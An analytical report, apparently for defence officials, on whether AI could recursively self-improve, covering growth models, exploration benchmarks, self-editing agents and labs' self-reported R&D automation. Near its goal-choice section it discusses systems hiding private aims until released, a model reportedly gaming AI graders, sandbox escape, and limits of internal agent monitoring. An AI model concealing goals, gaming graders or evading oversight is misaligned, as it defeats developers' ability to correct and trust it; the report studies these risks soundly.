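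Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If the firms responded by buying much more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. Using raw computing, the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which favours an intelligence explosion. But frontier models were also getting bigger, and experiments on bigger models need more computing. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of nearly frontier size instead, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

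Neither number deserves much trust. They come from only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every firm used a third as much computing on research as on training every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. The two ratios differ by a factor of 27, though they may not measure the same things. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio were the same across firms and years, but nobody outside the firms knows whether it was. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge a further problem with the favourable estimate. If raw computing were the right measure, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the result.

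Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Under Whitfill and Wu's model, these may not be enough. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size allows a thousand times as many experiments, but this gain happens only once. Better algorithms reduce the computing an experiment needs, but they also make the frontier model more powerful, so an experiment that has to keep up with the frontier needs as much computing as before. The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to be nearly as big as the best model. Eth and Davidson concede that fewer experiments will be possible if so.

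Training time is a separate limit, since the biggest models take months to train. This would delay an explosion more than prevent it, if each run is shorter than the last. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they will fit into eight months. But developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs instead of improving models. If every run still took two months, even brilliant designers could produce only six generations a year.

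### Estimates of the feedback

Eth and Davidson summarise the simple model with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. It equals λ/β, so an explosion can occur only if *r* is above 1. Their best evidence was an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to about 4 for algorithms in general. They raised the figure to a range of about 1 to 4 to account for improvements that these studies miss, such as better prompting and entirely new abilities. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains had come while computing power was growing, and their scenario holds it fixed.

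They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can fully automate the research, hardware stays fixed and society does not intervene. This range reflects the uncertainty fairly, but it depends more on judgement than on data. Each upward adjustment could be as large as a factor of two, and a final range of 0.5 to 2 includes both a clear explosion and a clear slowdown. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) extended the work by modelling the initial jump in speed and how far software could improve before it reached its limits.

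Tadepalli's estimates are also inconclusive. The efficiency figure, which corresponds to *r*, is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the threshold of 2. The capability figure is much higher at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. That share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

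The capability figure also depends on a bold extrapolation. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need, and estimates how work divides between short and long tasks from 96 tasks in METR's tests. This implies that each time AI doubles the length of task it can complete, it takes over about 60% of the research work that people still do. If the hardest parts of research, such as deciding what is worth trying, are hard for reasons other than length, the real figure will be lower.

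Cunningham and colleagues looked instead at how strong the feedback is now. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, or how much software improves for a given increase in research effort;
- the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI;
- the increase in AI capability that comes from better software.

They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling every year. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and estimated the last number at about 6.5. The middle number, how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity, is harder to estimate. It must be about 15% for the product to exceed 1.

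Cunningham and colleagues had only rough evidence for the strength of this feedback. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers had reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when such gains were doubtful, and Claude Opus 4.8. Spread evenly over those 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, which is too weak to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback even weaker.

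Their conclusion is reasonable but fragile. An average over 16 points hides any recent change, and they believe the feedback is strengthening. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also move. One estimate they list has software efficiency improving tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% average they calculated. On the other hand, OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools rose 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

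Tadepalli's result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, who calculated whether today's feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. Tadepalli's conditions determine whether growth would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over more of the work at recent rates. A laboratory's feedback could therefore go from too weak to self-sustaining without a dramatic breakthrough. Developers' internal measurements are better evidence of how close they are to that point than either calculation.

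### Why revising an analysis is not enough

When the mobilisation-warning system described earlier corrects an exercise it counted twice, it improves a document but leaves *A* in the growth model unchanged. The software will start tomorrow's assessment with the same abilities and may well count another exercise twice. Further rounds of checking don't get easier either, because the obvious mistakes are usually corrected first.

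The system might instead write itself a better program for counting trains. That improvement lasts, but it doesn't make the system better at writing such programs, so the next improvement comes no sooner. Retraining on past mobilisations has the same limitation unless it also makes the system a better AI researcher. Self-improvement is recursive only if the gain increases the research effort that produces further gains.

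Whitfill and Wu mention a real system that helped improve AI, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. This agent, built on a language model, discovered algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Faster training could lead to a better model and then to a better AlphaEvolve, so the loop exists, but it is very weak. For progress to accelerate without more chips or people, later savings would have to arrive faster than the search for them got harder.

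An official who hears that a rival's system "improves itself" should therefore find out whether the change lasts and whether it makes the system better at making further changes. Even if it does both, progress may slow, as it does in the table when β = 1.5.

### Uses for a defence planner

The models are most useful for showing how much a technical lead would be worth. Suppose that two laboratories are identical except that one started six months later. In the table's cases, three years after the leader began, its software would be about five times as good as its rival's if β = 0.5, 1.4 times as good if β = 1, and only 1.2 times as good if β = 1.5. This assumes that the rival neither steals nor copies anything, which favours the leader. A government that expects the accelerating case will spend heavily to gain six months, and might even threaten a rival's data centres to avoid falling behind.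 In the slowing case, the advantage from the same head start shrinks every year. The published estimates are too uncertain to establish which case applies.

These models help identify which evidence to collect. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Eth and Davidson want companies to measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. They also warn that rapid software progress would make rules based on computing power outdated, which is a problem for measures such as the House bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. The evidence will be much harder to get for a foreign laboratory. Even for American companies, Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on the share of research budgets spent on running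 AI researchers.

The models cannot predict dates, and they do not measure military power. *A* is the quality of AI software, and a 32-fold improvement in it does not produce 32 times as many ships or a plan 32 times better. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. That acceleration could also run out, because AI can at most double the speed of software that already runs at half its maximum possible speed. A rival's AI could therefore improve very quickly at designing algorithms, and perhaps at breaking into networks, while getting only slightly better at judging whether an enemy general is bluffing.

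## Controlled tests of data-seeking and question-setting

The growth models treat research effort as a single quantity, but research also involves deciding what to look at and which questions are worth asking. Researchers have tested AI systems on both kinds of decision. Deciding what to look at is easier to test because a good choice has an exact definition.

### Expected information gain

The expected information gain of an observation is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty left after making it:

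EIG = H(θ) − E[H(θ | x)]

Here θ (theta) is what one wants to know, *x* is the result of the observation, and E is an average over the possible results. H is uncertainty in bits, which equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ for hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. For two equally likely hypotheses, the uncertainty is one bit.

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that an army is mobilising or not, and railway data gives the right answer 90% of the time. Whatever the data shows, the analyst ends up 90% sure of one answer, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, an expected gain of about 0.53 bits. A newspaper that is right 70% of the time leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty, an expected gain of only about 0.12. The analyst would need seven such newspapers to do slightly better than the railway data, and only if their mistakes were independent. If all seven copied one press release, they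 would provide no more information than one.

The measure ignores the resources an observation requires and what happens if the analyst is wrong. It also covers only hypotheses that somebody has already stated. If the troops are really moving to put down a revolt, and nobody has listed that possibility, the trains will look like mobilisation and the analyst will become 90% sure of something false. The formula would not reveal the missing hypothesis, or suggest hospital blood stocks as a source if nobody had thought of them. Expected information gain is therefore a good standard for choosing among permitted sources, but inventing a new hypothesis is a separate ability.

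### Finding hard facts on the open web

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts online. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, a paper from August 2025, explains that human trainers wrote the test's 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, politics and entertainment, each with a short answer that is hard to find and easy to check. A question might give several scattered facts about a short-lived television series and ask for its title. The test's creators confirmed that the models of the time, including an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent, could not answer the questions.

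An agent usually has to combine evidence from several sites, and what it reads on one page affects what it should look for next. Related tests isolate parts of this work. BrowseComp-Plus, for example, separates an agent's reasoning from its retrieval of documents, which helps show whether the agent failed to find the evidence or to understand it.

Scores have risen quickly. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a survey from November 2025, reported near-zero success on end-to-end web-search tasks even for the best models. That is now out of date. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبن إيه آي» تطلق «GPT-6.2» لتحسين فهم الصور وتنفيذ التعليمات المعقدة*, the chat version of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 64.5% on the company's internal version of BrowseComp at the highest reasoning setting, up from 54.4% for its predecessor. These are OpenAI's own results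 on its own variant of the test, so they are better evidence of improvement between the two models than of how either compares with a competitor's. Independent checks are expensive. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, an academic paper, cut BrowseComp to 120 questions because running all of them would cost too much for most university laboratories.

An agent could also do very well on BrowseComp without learning when to stop searching, because every question has an answer that somebody has already found. In practice, an analyst who looks for signs of mobilisation may have to conclude that the evidence doesn't exist, or that it exists only behind a password.

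### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Unlike a BrowseComp agent, a player of ARC-AGI-3 starts without knowing the goal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. In one of the preview games that ARC Prize described, the player has to carry a symbol around a map and transform it until it matches another object. Nobody tells the player that the symbol matters, how to change it, or that the goal is to match it to the object.

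The foundation's paper on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning. It describes goal-setting as deciding what to aim for based on the agent's "own intrinsic drive" and clues in the environment. That description overstates what the games test, because the system has to infer a goal, which is difficult, but does not choose one. Every official run starts with a prompt that includes the sentence "Your goal is to win", and the designers have already decided what counts as winning.

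The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

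S = (h / a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is a human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (The credit for beating the baseline has a cap.) Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, because those levels carry 1, 2 and 3 of the 15 available points.

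The squared term is meant to penalise blind search, which worked rather well in the preview. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, built a program that learned nothing but mapped every state it reached and systematically tried actions it had not yet used. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels, far more than agents based on the leading language models of the time. A program can thus collect plenty of new data without any model of what the data is for, although it wastes many moves. ARC Prize responded by requiring that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

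### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The best score at release was half a percent. These are the leading results since then on the games that ARC Prize keeps private and uses to test commercial models, all with its standard software:

| Date, 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

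A system could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing some games perfectly and failing at others. That score is also not obviously worse than an ordinary person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from records of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

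Some of the improvement may have come from training aimed at this type of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well when a game used common mechanics, and on one such puzzle it stated the hidden rules before making a move. But it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, though his test cannot identify what Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. Both explanations could be partly right, and the same doubt applies to Astra, which came out after Opus 5.

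### Why the same model scored 99.9%

A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its environment. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the visible notes a model writes but discards the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI found that this hurt GPT-5.6 Sol's performance because the model had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with "compaction", which summarises older material. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

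The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, which is unfair to Opus 5 because its score came from the harder private games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, nevertheless accepted OpenAI's settings as legitimate because they are general-purpose and available to all customers. He would still rule out software built with knowledge of the benchmark.

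ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the "Provider Adapter" used for the 99.9% score preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction. The 99.9% and 62.7% scores came from different reasoning settings, but this hardly matters because Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every setting. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

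Memory therefore explains most of the gap. Exploration takes extra moves at first and saves moves later, but only if the player remembers what it found. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Officials should use the standard figure to compare models, but the higher figure is more relevant for judging what a rival's system might do, because a rival has no reason to limit its own model's memory.

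Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, both from November. The list does not specify the harness, so these scores should not be compared with the 62.7%. Smaller and cheaper models score much lower. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test of fixed puzzles that supplies worked examples, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at finding a rule in supplied data is evidently a poor guide to skill at collecting the data.

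A score is also weak evidence of *how* a player explored. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they worked out the games, so that researchers could compare their reasoning with the public records of AI play. Astra's notes, which give some idea of its method, compressed each game into a private algebraic shorthand that tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving guards as it encountered them. This looks much like forming and checking hypotheses. But the games are deterministic and their rules never change. ARC Prize cautions that they lack the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

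### A model that writes its own problems

In all these tests, people supplied the problem. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that writes problems for itself and trains on them. All the problems concern short computer programs. The loop runs as follows:

1. The model generates a small stock of starting problems.
2. It looks at some earlier problems and writes a new program, with an input for it.
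3. A computer runs the program and rejects it if the code is invalid or unsafe, or if it doesn't give the same output every time. The run also supplies the correct answer.
4. The model tries to solve the problem, and the computer checks its answer.
5. Training adjusts the model's weights to reward both good problems and correct solutions, and the next round begins.

Suppose the program removes duplicates from a list and sorts what is left, so that the input 3, 1, 3 gives the output 1, 3. The model can turn this program into three kinds of problem. In *deduction*, it gets the program and the input and must predict the output. In *abduction*, it gets the program and the output and must find an input that would produce it. In *induction*, it gets several inputs and outputs, with a short description, and must write the program.

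The reward for proposing a problem depends on how hard the model finds it. If the model never solves the problem, the reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward is one minus the share of attempts that succeed, so it is 0.75 if two attempts in eight succeed and zero if they all do. The loop therefore favours problems at the edge of the model's ability, and these get harder as the model improves.

The model chooses which program to write next, and nobody reviews the choice, but people decided everything else, including the three kinds of problem, the checks and the rewards. The model could not choose to study crop disease, for example, because no program could run the proposal and return a correct answer. The method uses "zero data" only in the sense that it needs no problems written by people. It starts with a language model that has already learned from a great deal of human text.

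The task generation in *Absolute Zero* is close to what the Beijing institute's Tong test requires. In both, people rather than the system set the standard for which tasks are worth doing. *Absolute Zero* uses a formula for difficulty, and the Tong test relies on values such as safety.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Proposing a research question gives a system more freedom and is much harder to score. Si and colleagues ran the two best-known experiments, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises. In the first, a language model with access to published papers generated 4,000 rough ideas for each research topic. The system removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss-style tournament, which paired ideas with similar records. Experts then rated the AI's ideas and other experts' ideas without knowing which were which, and judged the AI's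 more novel.

A novel idea may still be a bad one. For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, from either the AI or an expert. Reviewers rated the finished projects. The average ratings changed as follows:

| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
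| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Once people tried the ideas, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' on every measure. On effectiveness, the AI's ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the experts' fell from 4.83 to 4.78. The AI's ideas lost their apparent advantage, but the study doesn't establish that they were worse, because the final difference was not statistically significant.

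Si and colleagues attributed the problem to the AI's ideas and to how they were judged, after ruling out the possibility that the researchers had spoiled the ideas by changing them. Reviewers often have to guess whether a proposal would work until the project is finished and they can see the results. The selection process probably made things worse, because a system that chooses the most attractive of thousands of ideas will tend to pick ones that look better than they are. The experts presumably did not have thousands of drafts to choose from.

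The AI ideas in these studies are well over a year old, and no one seems to have published a replication with 2026 models. Newer papers take a different approach. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the whole distribution of AI ideas with the ideas in human-written papers. This is useful because a system could write excellent individual proposals and still direct every laboratory in a country to the same few subjects. The paper also cites evidence that AI reviewers focus on technical validity and give too little weight to novelty. Replacing the expert judges with a model would therefore make such studies cheaper but not necessarily better.

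*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists as still open the obvious next step of feeding experimental results back into the system that proposes the ideas. *Absolute Zero* can do this within seconds because its experiments are short programs. In most sciences, this feedback would take months and might be unclear.

### Goals that a scoring rule cannot detect

For data-seeking, these tests show that the best systems can choose well among permitted sources and explore an unfamiliar environment at least as efficiently as people. They do not show a system gaining access it was not given, because the designers decide beforehand what it can reach. ARC Prize reported no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox where it ran code, which is mildly reassuring but covers only one set of games. The behaviour of agents on real systems is much better evidence of whether they seek unauthorised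 access.

Systems can generate sub-questions and propose research questions within a topic people have chosen. The quality of those proposals is less certain than their novelty. None of the tests shows a system choosing its own final goal, and a higher score wouldn't show that either.

A fixed scoring rule, such as the one in ARC-AGI-3, measures how well a system's behaviour serves the scorer's goal, but not whether the system shares that goal. A system that lost interest in winning a game and arranged the coloured cells in a pattern it preferred would score zero, as would a system that had no idea how to play. A system with a private aim that it could pursue only after its developers released it would have reason to play well, and would get the same score as one that simply did as it was told.

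The blogger thezvi describes a milder version of this problem in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complaining that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, training has left the model with an aim that its developers did not intend, and tests with an automatic grader would tend to reward that aim instead of exposing it.

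A better test of goal choice would remove the score. Researchers could give a system time and tools but no assignment, and see whether it sought the same end in different settings, even when that meant giving up something else it usually pursued. The Tong test's unattended cup is a simple version of leaving a system without an assignment. A consistent preference would still not prove that the system had chosen its goal independently, since training could have instilled it, as the Beijing researchers intend to do with safety. A defence official may care less about where the preference came from than about whether the system would keep acting on it after being ordered to stop.

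## Measurements of AI systems improving AI

Under the growth models, a system counts as self-improving only if it gets better at making AI and each gain brings the next one sooner. Some researchers have built small systems that edit themselves, and others have tested how far agents get on a real research question. The leading developers have begun to publish records of how much of their own work AI does. The small systems are the easiest to examine, but only the developers' records cover the models that would worry a defence ministry, and outsiders can check very little in those records.

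### A coding agent that rewrites itself

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about a practical AI system. A new search tool, for example, might help the system or confuse it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) therefore replaced the proof with a test.

Their system is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the program that gives it tools and instructions. It began with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, and went through this loop 80 times:

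1. A selection rule picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have had few offspring.
2. That agent looks through the logs of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The result is a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming problems, and then more if it does well enough.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

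The best agent solved 50% of the problems it was given from SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to real software, while the original solved 20%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains came from fairly ordinary changes. Agents gave themselves a way to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, made several attempts at each problem, and had a model choose the best attempt.

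Picking the best of 80 agents on a small set of problems will exaggerate the gain. The winning agent's score rose from 14% to 38% on a sample of 50 Polyglot problems, but the improvement was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench figure also comes from a sample and may be a little high. Most of the gain seems real, though. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

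Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes to its successors. This version improved early on but levelled off well before the full system did. That is decent evidence of recursion, because it suggests that the better agents were also better at modifying themselves. But the language model's weights, the benchmarks and the rule for selecting parents all stayed fixed. A run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would have kept improving. Even a steady rise would fall short of an intelligence explosion, which needs doubling times to shrink.

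### A model that writes its own training material

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) did roughly the reverse in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Their method, SEAL, lets a model change its own weights while the software around it stays the same.

SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of things that follow from it, and trains on the list. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the model tries several lists for each passage, and further training reinforces whichever list led to the best answers, which trains the model to write material it can learn from.

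A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, got these results on questions about single passages:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before practice | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after practice | 47.0% |

Practice added 7.3 points, and only that gain counts as learning how to improve. Beating GPT-4.1's notes is impressive for such a small model, but anyone with access to GPT-4.1 could have had nearly all the benefit without SEAL. The model overtook those notes after two rounds of practice, and later rounds added less and less, whereas recursive self-improvement would produce growing gains.

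In SEAL's other result, practice raised the success rate on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from 20% to 72.5%. But the evaluation used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best human-designed settings, which scored 100%.

SEAL has two further limits. The model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. And although it writes its own training material, someone else has to supply the questions and answers used to test it on each passage.

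### Successors in 2026

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that collects new data. Like SEAL, however, it lets the model choose only its training data and some settings, which a fixed procedure applies.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a more ambitious successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which considers the performance of all an agent's descendants when choosing where to search next. This makes sense because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, scores twice fell below the parent's on the way to an agent that beat all its predecessors.

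The successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that bears most directly on recursion is *Hyperagents* (2026), which lets an agent edit the procedure it uses to propose and apply changes to itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not need this because editing oneself is a programming task, so an agent that got better at programming would probably also get better at editing itself. Hyperagents are also meant for tasks outside programming. Getting better at a task like marking essays would not make an agent better at editing itself, so the method of improvement has to improve separately.

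The paper's phrase "any computable task" is a weaker claim than it seems. The agents consist of Python code, which can express any computation, but that is also true of the Python a beginner writes. Making a procedure editable also doesn't guarantee that the edits will compound.

### Agents with a research question and six days

Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor SEAL trained a more capable model from scratch, which is the most expensive part of AI research. Both also had a benchmark to improve on, whereas researchers often have to work out for themselves what would count as progress.

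Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on that harder kind of work. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The human researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work.

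The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The graders also knew they were marking an AI's answer to their own question, and having just spent months on one approach, they may have been hard on another. But they were unusually well placed to spot mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method partly because blind peer review, the usual alternative, is overloaded and rather random.

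Models do much better on tasks whose answers are already known. Anthropic's June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less saturated the test fifteen months later. The contrast with the NeurIPS tests suggests that the agents there failed mainly at deciding what to try and recognising whether it had worked. Those skills are closer to setting questions than to programming.

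### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work an AI can take on. METR records how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

When Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, it was referring to tasks that would take a skilled person that long. The model might finish one in a fraction of the time, and officials cannot infer from the figure how long an agent could run unattended.

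A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most military purposes. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its horizon for an 80% chance of success at only 27 minutes.

Those two numbers also help explain why the measure is fragile. With METR's type of curve, they imply that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the model had succeeded on 60% of five-hour tasks instead of 50%, its horizon would have been nearly ten hours. With ten tasks of about that length, one more success would make that difference. METR thought the top of its range for Opus 4.5, more than 20 hours, was probably noise.

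The problem gets worse as models improve. A strong model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, so METR has to extrapolate beyond its data to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR described Mythos Preview as being at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Adding longer tasks is slow because somebody has to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes. These tasks would also need clear scoring, so even a very long horizon would not show whether agents can do the kind of research they failed at in the NeurIPS tests.

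### Anthropic's and OpenAI's records of their own work

AI developers can see what work their staff hand over to AI, which no benchmark captures. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The most widely reported is its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved.

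At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

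Only AL5 clearly involves question-setting. At that level, an AI would identify a problem, decide what work the problem required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. So even for the 26%, someone at Anthropic assigned the work.

Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If Claude's ratings are biased toward its own work, 26% is too high. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is harder to explain by such a bias, unless the rater or the records also changed.

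"Supervises" may also suggest closer attention than people can give. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks, but only about 50 a week went to human reviewers. These are security checks, and staff presumably look at far more of the research. Still, they cannot follow 30,000 agents step by step.

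Anthropic has also reported results on a single engineering task, making some training code run faster. Earlier models in the series made the code run about 3 times faster, and later ones about 52 times faster.

OpenAI made a comparable claim in September, when it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. A system that needs this much help can be very useful, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, measured its own systems.

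### METR's inspection of Anthropic

METR published a partial outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

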